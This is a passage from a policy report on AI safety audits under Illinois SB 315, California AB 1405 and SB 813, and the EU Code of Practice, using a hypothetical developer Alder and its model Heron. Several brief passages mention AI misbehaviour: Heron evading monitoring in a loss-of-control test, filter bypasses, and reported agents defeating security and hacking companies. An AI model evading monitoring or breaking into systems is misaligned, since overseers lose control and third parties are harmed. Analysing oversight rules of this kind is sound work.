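This argument is strong against compulsory model evaluations but much weaker against the clause that California dropped. The 2030 auditor would have compared a company's conduct with its own written plan, which is ordinary work for a compliance auditor. Alder's auditor could have established whether staff asked the 200 questions without knowing whether 200 was the right number. The auditor would still have needed some technical judgment, for instance to decide whether staff had run the test properly, which is presumably why the committee wanted a safety expert on every audit team.

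The committee replied that waiting would not by itself produce a market. Firms have little reason to train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy, and without regular audits there is little experience to base standards on. A fixed date several years away gives firms a reason to prepare. Disclosure also creates some demand, because a company may be embarrassed to report that it used no outsiders. Bommasani and colleagues hoped for a "race to the top" in safety practices, but expected it to come from disclosure together with third-party verification.

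The report's historical examples support both sides. Building codes reached their present balance of safety and cost through long trial and error, which suggests that rules need not be perfect before they take effect. But the United States required seat belts in new cars only in 1968, after much fact-finding and debate, nearly a decade after Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt. Seat belts were proven by then, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that audits make frontier models safer. The report cautions that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

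Both arguments leave out a weakness in the 2030 clause, which gave auditors four years to prepare but made no public body responsible for writing audit standards or defining independence. SB 1047 had assigned a state agency to write the rules, but its start date came a year too early. Demand alone might have produced good standards by 2030, but it might equally have produced lenient ones that suited the companies paying for the audits. The legislature could have dealt with this by assigning an agency to write the standards and keeping the 2030 date. Immature standards were a good reason to delay the audit, but the committee had already allowed for that by choosing 2030.

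## What must the annual audits in Illinois check?

Illinois made a similar audit compulsory less than a year after California dropped its audit clause. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later. Auditors will check whether a developer has published a frontier AI framework, followed it and been truthful about it. They don't have to judge whether the framework is good enough to keep people safe.

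### Who needs an auditor, and from when

The requirement covers only large frontier developers, wherever they are based. According to a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the act sets no minimum level of activity in Illinois.

From January 1, 2027, these developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and pay part of the cost of administering the act. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see who should be publishing audit reports.

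A developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act counts revenue from the preceding calendar year. Suppose Alder already trains frontier models, earned $300 million in 2027, and passes $500 million in 2028 revenue on March 1. It first qualifies on January 1, 2029, and needs an auditor from April 1, 2029. A company that earned $600 million in 2027 and started training its first frontier model on March 1, 2028 would qualify that day and need an auditor from May 30, 2028.

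The 90 days apply only to the audit. Alder would need a published framework on January 1, 2029, the day it qualified.

The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit and doesn't specify the period the audit must cover. Companies that are already large when the mandate starts must have their frameworks in place that day, so an auditor hired in January 2028 would have little to check at first. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the first compulsory one. A company wouldn't have to publish the trial's results, so it could fix any problems privately.

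### What the report must contain

The audit covers compliance with section 10 of the act. That section closely follows SB 53's rules on the ten-subject framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false or misleading statements.

The act's text requires a narrower audit than Levi and colleagues describe. They say the audit covers the act's obligations in general, but the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers are in other sections. If Alder reported a serious incident a month late, the auditor could leave this out unless Alder had promised in its own framework to report on time.

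In the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly, which is the version both chambers passed, the auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
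- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The act does not define "substantially complied" or "material". Lawyers generally use "substantial compliance" to mean meeting the main requirements despite minor lapses, and a court would probably start from that meaning.

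The drafting history partly clarifies the act's wording. The first draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of May 11, would have required the auditor to report "any identified instances of noncompliance". A rewrite of May 19, also titled *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), introduced the wording that became law. If Alder's staff asked Heron 198 questions about pathogens instead of the promised 200, the auditor would have had to report this under the first draft but can probably omit it under the act. The change spares readers a list of trivial lapses, but it lets an auditor paid by the developer decide which lapses are trivial.

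Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make its staff follow its rules. DLA Piper points out that the act doesn't define this term either. But the auditor must cover the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for implementation, which apparently means implementation of the framework. At Alder, a named executive approves each release. The auditor would have to find out whether she sees the test results in time and whether she could delay a release in practice. This part of the report gives the auditor the most room for judgment, because the controls can be weak even if Alder has broken no rule.

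### A skipped test and a weak test

Alder promises in its framework that staff will ask every new model the 200 questions before release. In June 2029 it releases a successor to Heron, and the auditor finds no record that staff asked the questions. A manager explains that they ran out of time and assumed the old filter would be enough.

The auditor must report this. Section 10 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and it would be hard to argue that skipping the main test for biological risk was immaterial. The report would have to include the manager's reasons and any recommendations, such as blocking a release until the executive has seen the score. If Alder had written in its transparency report that it ran the test, the auditor would have to report a second violation. The auditor might still conclude that Alder had "substantially complied" overall, because the act doesn't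 specify how many material deviations would rule out that conclusion.

Suppose Alder had promised much less. Under this framework, staff ask the model ten questions, once each, and count a refusal as a wrong answer. The new model refuses all ten and scores zero, so Alder releases it without a filter. An external evaluator would object that someone who rewords the questions might get the answers. But Alder asked the questions, compared the score with its threshold and published an accurate summary, as it had promised, so the auditor has no deviation from the framework to report.

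### How far can an auditor judge the framework itself?

The act gives auditors little basis for criticizing a weak framework. A developer must describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds and reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, but no clause requires the thresholds or safeguards to be adequate. The act also lacks an equivalent of the "reasonable care" that SB 1047 would have required. The auditor's recommendations concern policies and processes "for ensuring compliance" rather than better tests.

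There are a few exceptions. If Alder's framework left out one of the ten subjects, such as the risks from using models internally, the omission itself would violate section 10. If Alder had committed to an industry standard that required more thorough testing, testing with only the ten questions would break that commitment. And if Alder claimed that the ten questions ruled out biological misuse, the auditor could report the claim as misleading, unless Alder made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

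The auditor may also volunteer an opinion, since the act lists what the report must include and doesn't forbid additions. But Alder negotiates the contract and could limit the work to what the act requires. An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has little reason to insist on a broader audit.

*Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" for this reason and argues that the requirement can achieve its purpose only if developers publish concrete frameworks. Illinois does little to make them do so, because it does not require auditors to point out passages too unclear to check, as California's dropped clause would have.

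As in California, Alder could also replace the 200 questions with the weaker test shortly before a release if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor would check whether Alder had published both, and readers could at least ask why it had lowered its standard.

This kind of audit can still expose a broken promise, which outsiders usually can't discover. But it works best on companies that have promised something specific. Companies that promise little have less to fear from an audit, which gives every developer another reason to promise less.

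### What the public and the state can see

The developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If Alder received its report on October 1, 2029, it would have until October 31.

The developer makes the redactions itself, and the act doesn't require anyone to approve them in advance. As in California, the developer may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but must normally describe and justify what it removed. The attorney general could sue if a developer removed so much that the published report no longer complied with the act, but might have to start the case without knowing what was missing.

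State officials have no clear right to the full report. The May 11 draft would have let the agency and the attorney general see it on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. The act lets them request only a version with the same kinds of redactions as the public one, which adds little to the copy they already receive. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general request the full report.

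Yet the act exempts unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the agency or attorney general from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected the state to obtain some of them. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the attorney general might obtain one in a lawsuit. The exemption also covers the auditor's notes and working papers if the state obtains them.

The developer must keep the full report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) interprets this as the time "the model" is deployed, while DLA Piper interprets it as the time the company deploys any frontier model. If Alder withdrew Heron in 2031 but kept selling its successor, it could discard a report on Heron in 2036 under the first reading but not the second. DLA Piper's reading is closer to the text. It also makes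 more sense because the audit concerns a company and may cover several models.

### Penalties

A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The same limits apply if it fails to publish the report, breaks its own framework or makes a false statement that the act forbids. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A company that fails to file its disclosure statement faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, which the agency can impose after a hearing.

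The penalty for breaking a framework doesn't depend on the auditor's verdict. The penalty clause contains neither "substantially" nor "material", so the attorney general could in principle sue Alder over a lapse that the auditor thought too small to report. A clean audit would probably help Alder, but the act gives it no immunity. A bad audit has no automatic consequences, so Alder wouldn't have to follow the recommendations or withdraw the model, but the published report might give the attorney general the evidence for a lawsuit.

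The act contains no penalty for the auditor, unlike SB 1047 and the audit clause that California dropped in 2025. The attorney general therefore couldn't seek a penalty under the act against an auditor who ignored a skipped test, though the auditor might still lose clients or face a claim under general law.

### How the bill passed

Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed the first draft on May 11, 2026. According to LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27. Members of both parties sponsored it.

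At a hearing on May 13, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from being an auditor (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). A rewrite six days later added rules on auditors' competence and financial interests, required auditors to disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and moved the first audits from 2027 to 2028. Curran later co-sponsored the bill.

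Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, had all asked for changes. The news reports don't identify who wanted the auditor to report only material deviations, or who wanted the state to see less of the report.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. In Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), Anthropic described the bill as a baseline built from practices that leading companies already followed voluntarily. In 2024, Anthropic had worried about auditors judging "reasonable care" under a state agency's binding rules. Illinois adopted neither that standard nor such rules, which may have made this audit easier for Anthropic to accept.

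In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI favours state laws that "mirror one another" until the United States has a national standard. Uniformity is a good reason to copy most of California's and New York's laws, but it doesn't explain OpenAI's support for an audit that neither state required.

Pritzker signed the bill on July 6 despite requests for a veto. According to the Daily Herald, he said at the signing that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation.

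### Why trade groups opposed the audit

Most of the criticism concerned the lack of standards. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, testified that no recognized standards, certified auditors or established methods existed for safety audits of frontier models. NetChoice later asked for a veto, arguing that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk penalties of up to $3 million. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards.

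NetChoice overstated its case. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, and the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which it criticized as vague, doesn't appear in the enrolled text. TechNet's objection would have been stronger against SB 1047, whose auditors would have judged whether a developer had been careful enough. An auditor doesn't need a national standard of AI safety to check whether Alder's staff asked 200 questions.

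But the groups did identify a gap. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't make anyone responsible for developing standards for frontier AI. Accountants have general standards for checking whether a company followed a set of rules. Those offer little help in deciding whether staff ran a test for biological risk properly or whether a shortcut was material, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts from the same records.

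Several groups also thought the mandate was premature. CCIA (2026), an association of computer and communications companies, asked for a veto because of the audit's "practical and implementation concerns". The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) doubted that there were enough qualified auditors and wanted Illinois to wait for results from California and New York. Those results would have provided evidence only about disclosure, because neither state requires audits.

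Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's main sponsor in the House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers the time before 2028 sufficient and expects the law to help auditing expertise develop. However, the act gives auditors about 18 months from its signing, much less than the four years California's committee had planned.

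Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, complained that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue threshold resolves most of this complaint, at least for independent startups. Kudon also argued that the law would apply to more companies as the industry grew. That is likely, but a company with that much revenue can afford legal advice.

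His objection about uniformity was better founded. He had expected three states to follow the same framework, but Illinois added a major duty that the other two lacked. The act lets a developer comply with an equivalent federal regime instead, if the state agency has designated one. That regime must also require independent audits. Morrison Foerster notes that the California and New York laws lack this condition. The federal audits would also have to cover the reporting of critical safety incidents, which Illinois's own audit does not cover.

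## How does California regulate auditors without requiring an audit?

On September 9, 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate the people who check AI systems but don't require developers to hire them. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but makes no public body responsible for vetting the auditors or setting their standards. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of auditors in California and sets rules for their work. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess the risks of AI systems.

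California legislators first tried several times to require audits. SB 53 and other bills, including ones on companion chatbots and AI in health care, lost their audit clauses during the legislative process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing. The committee quoted a letter in which CalChamber and three technology associations called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. The committee inferred that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who may audit and how. If so, regulating auditors first could make a later mandate easier to pass.

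### Which audits need a registered auditor

Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from selling or conducting "covered AI audits", which check a company's controls for complying with state law. The enacted text, as reproduced by CalMatters, defines the term exactly as SB 813 does. The act has no computation or revenue threshold, so it applies to auditors of a small company's hiring software as well as auditors of a frontier developer.

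An earlier draft covered only audits that a state statute required, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) noted that no statute required one. The enacted definition also covers voluntary audits, so the register can have some effect even if California never requires audits.

SB 53 requires Alder to follow its own framework. If Alder hires a firm to check whether its procedures make staff follow the framework, the firm must be registered. An external evaluator who asks Heron about pathogens probably doesn't need to register, because she is testing the model and not Alder's controls. It is less clear whether she must register to test the filter, because Alder promised the filter in its framework, which arguably makes it a system Alder needs to comply with SB 53. The agency that runs the register could settle this by regulation.

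The act also leaves "state law" undefined. Auditors must list the California laws under which they work, which suggests that the term doesn't cover an audit against the Illinois act alone. But the two states' rules on frameworks are similar enough that an auditor who checks Alder's controls for Illinois will also be checking controls that California requires, so a cautious firm would register.

### What auditors must disclose and report

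The Government Operations Agency, which SB 1047 would have put in charge of audit rules, will run the register. Auditors must give the agency their contact details, any certifications, a description of their services in up to 500 words, and their standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid. The agency will publish this information, though auditors may redact trade secrets from the procedure. Auditors must also report material changes within 90 days and display their registration number in advertisements.

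The act doesn't require auditors to pass an exam or have a minimum level of experience to register, and the agency must post a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The act requires audit teams to have the necessary skills and sets rules on conflicts of interest, but the agency may discover a breach only after the audit. A client can therefore learn from a registration number that an auditor has disclosed its methods and accepted certain duties, but little about how good the auditor is.

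After a covered audit, the auditor must give the client a report containing:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
- measures that would reasonably address each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the client has adopted and followed the internal safety standards within the audit's scope;
- the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access;
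- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the act.

The Illinois act has no equivalent of the item on limitations. If Alder refused to hand over three days of monitoring logs, a California auditor would have to record the gap if it was material. But the report goes only to Alder, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Alder could therefore announce that a registered auditor had examined its controls without disclosing the limitations, as long as the announcement didn't break SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

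Auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Appropriate standards aren't available for much of frontier AI, and the act doesn't provide substitutes.

The auditor must keep the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years. If Alder received a report in March 2029 and someone sued over one of its models in 2036, the auditor should still have that evidence.

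Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register too, but they can satisfy the act's reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards. This makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market.

### What happens to an auditor who breaks the rules

Anyone will be able to report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the act protects auditors' employees who do so. The agency can choose whether to investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, it must give them written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which must investigate them and report back.

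Removal would be a serious punishment for a firm that depends on compliance work, because the firm could no longer sell covered audits in the state. However, the act sets no fines, and its provision on removal and referral applies only to registered auditors. Someone who never registers would break the law by selling a covered audit, but the act names no penalty for this, so the attorney general might have to rely on California's general law against unlawful business practices.

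The 2025 draft expressly banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The enacted text omits this ban, but an auditor who lied in a report would still breach the duty to report findings objectively.

### What an independent verification organization does

An IVO's work is closer to model evaluation. To become an IVO under SB 813, an auditor must show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in identifying the metrics and methods for that assessment. At Alder, an IVO might test whether Heron can help someone make a biological weapon and how easily users can get past the filter. It would also have to justify its choice of tests.

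The Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements and the criteria for designation. Applicants will submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least each applicant's ability to assess risk, technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence. It must also create procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account factors such as false statements in an application, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity, since an IVO may hold detailed notes on how to make a model do something dangerous.

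When the agency draws up the criteria, it must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must then report the groups' findings to the legislature.

The act doesn't define an acceptable level of risk or require the agency to define one. Suppose one IVO would tolerate a filter that fails in 9 out of 100 attacks, while another would tolerate only 1 in 100. The agency could designate both, and Alder could hire the first.

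Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report will summarise its standards and methods and describe any changes to its application, its governance or funding that bears on its independence. It doesn't have to contain the results of any assessment. The January 2026 version, also in the text from CalMatters, would have required aggregated results, the remedies IVOs had prescribed, and whether companies had carried them out.

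The act states that it doesn't require a company to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit before developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer might still hire an IVO to reassure customers or to have something to show a court, but the first versions of the bill offered a much larger incentive.

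### How SB 813 changed

In March 2025, McNerney replaced the contents of SB 813, an unrelated bill, with a plan for private AI regulators called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. The attorney general would designate them for three years at a time. They would set safety standards, certify AI models and applications that met them, and revoke certification from those that no longer did. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those who obtained a certificate would gain protection in court.

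| Version | Public body in charge | Role of the private bodies | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Set standards and certify models | A certificate is a defense to liability |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Set standards and certify models | A certificate creates a presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Set standards and certify models, now under the name IVO | No special effect |
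| July 2026 | A new state commission, which also writes standards | Assess whether models substantially exceed the legal minimum | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Enacted, September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Assess risks | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Suppose a private regulator certifies Heron in March. In June, an agent running on Heron misplaces a decimal point and orders ten times the right dose of a drug for a patient named Ortiz. The overdose damages her kidneys, and she sues Alder for negligence.

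Under the March 2025 version, Alder could have defeated the claim by producing the certificate, even if Ortiz proved Alder had been careless. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

Under the May version, the court would have presumed that Alder had taken reasonable care. Ortiz could have rebutted this with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption, such as an email in which an engineer warned that Heron misread decimals and a manager postponed the repair. She would have lost without such evidence, but if she had it, the certificate would no longer have decided whether Alder had taken reasonable care.

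This presumption was weaker than it sounds. A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove carelessness anyway, and the bill required less evidence to rebut the presumption than the "clear and convincing" evidence required by Ohio's bill. The presumption would have helped Alder most if Ortiz couldn't obtain the company's internal records, where most of the evidence would be.

Under the enacted law, the court makes no presumptions. Alder can point out that it was audited, and Ortiz can reply that the auditor never looked at medical uses. A court would probably have heard both arguments even without the new clause. The clause also applies only to audits that follow a standard "identified under this chapter", and the agency has not identified any yet. Ignoring such a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable.

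### The idea of regulatory markets

The 2025 versions resemble the "regulatory markets" proposed by legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while an industry that regulates itself isn't accountable to the public. In their scheme, a government decides which outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete to find cheaper or better methods, and the government supervises the regulators rather than every company directly.

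The findings in the 2025 bill included similar claims that specialised private bodies could update standards faster than a government agency and that legal protection would turn compliance into "a competitive advantage".

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Under the theory, the government guards against this by measuring outcomes and withdrawing the licence of any regulator whose clients do badly. This could work for frequent harms such as billing errors, because a lenient regulator's clients would soon have more of them. It works poorly for catastrophic risk, because the clients of a strict regulator and a lenient one might both go ten years without a catastrophe. SB 813 would have let the attorney general revoke a regulator's designation after a certified model caused "a significant harm", which would be far too late if the harm were an engineered epidemic.

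The bill also departed from the theory in two ways. It didn't require developers to buy regulation from a private regulator, relying instead on the promise of legal protection to persuade them. And each private regulator would propose its own standards in a plan that the attorney general could accept or reject but not modify, whereas Hadfield and Clark would have the government choose the outcomes.

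### Objections in the committees

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of the March version, called the certificate an "immunity shield". It argued that people who can't be sued have less reason to be careful, and that immunity leaves injured people to bear losses they didn't cause. A supporter could answer that a rigorous certifier would prevent many of those injuries in the first place. That answer depends on the quality of the certifiers, and the committee found few guarantees of it:

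- The bill required the attorney general to assess a certifier's independence from the AI industry but gave no threshold or specific factors for doing so.
- Certifiers would audit their own independence each year.
- A certifier could tailor its plan to one part of the market and still certify products outside it.
- Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought that only a handful of bodies would qualify.

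The last point doesn't prove the scheme was bad, since the few people with relevant expertise are likely to be the ones proposing such schemes. But it did give the sponsor an interest in a market with few competitors. The Reason Foundation's commentary *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the voluntary design but urged lawmakers to be cautious about setting expectations too early about who does the certifying.

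CalChamber and the Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, both opposed the March version, but the committee passed the bill 10 to 0 on April 29, 2025. The next version, dated May 1, replaced the defense with the presumption and required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for certifiers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee then warned of potentially significant costs to the state's justice department in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). It held the bill on May 23, according to Plural Policy (2025), a service that tracks legislation.

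McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. By July, the main dispute was over a proposed seven-member commission that would write two tiers of standards, one for meeting the law's minimum requirements and one for substantially exceeding them. CalChamber objected that seven people couldn't know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's usual rulemaking procedure, which allows public comment. TechNet expected conflicts with other states' schemes.

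The Alliance for Secure AI defended the commission, arguing that a standing body could keep standards current, while technical rules in a statute might be obsolete before they took effect.

CalChamber was right that seven members alone couldn't write good standards for every use of AI, but the bill already provided for working groups of outside experts. The legislature could have given the commission more staff, as the Assembly committee suggested. Instead, it won agreement by dropping both tiers and the commission that would have written the standards. The final text passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 39 to 0 on August 30 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

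### The governor's earlier deadlines

SB 813 gave the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish the requirements and criteria for IVOs, and AB 1405 gave it until January 1, 2029 to open the register. Nine days after the laws were enacted, Governor Newsom moved both deadlines earlier in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing recent cases in which AI agents had defeated their developers' security measures and hacked other companies.

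The agency must now finish its work on IVO requirements by May 1, 2027, eight months earlier than before. It must open the register, set the fees and create the system for reporting misconduct by December 1, 2027, 13 months earlier than before. The same order asked the agency to study, among other things, whether large frontier developers should have to admit IVOs to their laboratories.

The order doesn't mention the ban on unregistered auditors, so the ban still begins on January 1, 2029. Registration is voluntary for the 13 months before then. The earlier opening could still be useful in Illinois, where the first developers must hire auditors from January 1, 2028 and will be able to look up firms that have disclosed their methods.

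Newsom's deadlines bind the agency only as instructions from the governor. The order creates no rights enforceable in court, so if the agency missed the deadlines, only the later dates in the statutes would have legal force. Neither the order nor SB 813 sets a date for designating the first IVO. If the agency designated one on September 1, 2027, its first annual report could not arrive before September 1, 2028.

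## When does European law call for an external evaluator?

The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate their most capable models but lets them do all the testing themselves. Only companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice are expected to use external evaluators, unless one of the two exceptions applies.

### What the Act requires

Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers (roughly what the US laws call developers) must evaluate models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The article doesn't mention outside testers.

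The Act's recitals do mention external evaluators. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves. Recital 114 provides for testing before a model first goes on the market, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Because of the "or", Alder could probably comply with Article 55 by having its own staff test Heron thoroughly. The words "as appropriate" give the European Commission some room to argue that a particular model needs outside testing, but it would have to explain why.

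### What signatories agree to do

The Code's expectation is in Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its *Safety & Security Chapter*. The appendix's main sentence has four parts.

External evaluations come "in addition to internal model evaluations", so hiring an evaluator doesn't excuse Alder's staff from testing Heron.

The evaluators must be independent and "adequately qualified", which the Code defines by their expertise, information security and willingness to protect trade secrets. They must also "conduct model evaluations", so Alder couldn't satisfy the clause by paying a professor just to read Alder's own test results.

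An external evaluation must follow the rest of Appendix 3, which sets the same standards for internal and external tests. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as likely misusers would, and must check whether the safeguards withstand an attack. Asking Heron 200 questions once each, without rewording any that it refuses, would not meet these standards.

Finally, the clause applies "with regards to the systemic risk", so a company has to consider each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must assess at least four:

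- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- humans losing control of the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

One firm could evaluate Heron for all four if it had the expertise. But a biology laboratory's report on pathogens wouldn't count towards the cyberattack evaluation.

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment, which includes these evaluations, before placing a model on the market. It must repeat the assessment if it has reason to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and normally every six months for its most capable models. It may reuse earlier work that is still appropriate, so a repeat assessment doesn't necessarily require a new external evaluation.

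During development, the Code calls only for lighter tests, which don't have to follow Appendix 3 or involve outsiders. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. An external evaluation just before release can come too late to prevent this kind of harm, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

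### When a model is similar to a safe one

A signatory doesn't need an external evaluator for a risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must itself meet three conditions:

- it went on the market before the chapter appeared on July 10, 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for AI, has received the report;
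- the signatory knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, which the Code assumes if the signatory developed it;
- there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The signatory then compares the new model with the reference model. The signatory must not reasonably foresee the new model causing the harm in a materially different way. The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of both general ability and abilities specific to the risk. The signatory must also not know of any other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could materially increase the risk, and must allow a wide safety margin for errors in the comparison.

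Most flagship models fail the benchmark condition, since companies usually release them because they are more capable. Suppose Heron scores 82 on a general benchmark and Alder's previous model, Egret, scored 64. Alder probably can't use this exception for any of the four risks, even if both models score 30 on a test of manipulation. The exception is more useful for cheaper or slightly modified versions of a model, which would otherwise take up evaluators' time for little benefit.

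However, the Code lets companies disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk. Small increases could add up over several releases if a company compares each new model with the one before it. The Code doesn't expressly require a comparison with the last model that outsiders tested. The AI Office could still object, because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

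### When a company can't appoint an evaluator

A signatory may also go ahead without an external evaluator if it fails to appoint a qualified one "despite using early search efforts". It must promptly notify the evaluators it has identified. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. This is only an example, so a company could search in another way, and a call of that length might not be enough if the company opened it too late.

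The word "appoint" broadens this exception, because a company might find a suitable evaluator but fail to appoint it if the evaluator has no free staff or the two can't agree on a contract. The Code doesn't specify how much a company must be willing to pay or whether it must delay a release until an evaluator is available. A company that offered an unreasonably low fee would have trouble showing it had made a real effort, but the AI Office would first have to find out about the fee.

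The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, it should demand better results from its own tests or add safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how much better the results must be.

Small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, may ask for help in meeting the expectation from the AI Office, which can provide support or resources but doesn't have to.

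### One release from start to finish

Suppose Alder has signed the chapter and plans to release Heron in the EU on June 14, 2027. Heron is much more capable than Egret, so Alder needs external evaluators for all four risks. It opens a public call on February 1 and closes it on February 26, after 20 business days.

Alder appoints evaluators for cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological weapons and related risks. Two firms apply to test whether humans could lose control of Heron. One has never evaluated a model, and the other is qualified but has no free staff until September. Alder can probably rely on its failed search to go without an external evaluator for this risk, although the AI Office might ask why Alder didn't start looking the previous autumn.

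The three evaluators work from April 5 to April 30, again 20 business days, which is enough for most evaluations under the Code. The biology evaluator gets dangerous answers past the filter in 9 out of 100 attempts. Under the Code, Alder may still release Heron after this result, but only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. It must also tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluator's findings influenced that decision. Alder rebuilds the filter, tests it again and finds that 1 attempt in 100 now succeeds.

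For loss of control, Alder has only its own tests. Heron evaded monitoring in 2 of 1,000 attempts, and Alder's usual limit is 5 per 1,000. To allow for the lack of an external evaluation, Alder halves the limit to 2.5, and Heron still passes. If Heron had evaded monitoring 3 times, Alder would have needed more safeguards. The Code requires Alder to make some such allowance, but Alder itself chose to halve the limit.

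By June 14, Alder must give the AI Office a Model Report, which is the Code's name for a detailed account of a model's risks and safeguards. The report must explain:

- why Alder chose the three evaluators, and what access and resources they received;
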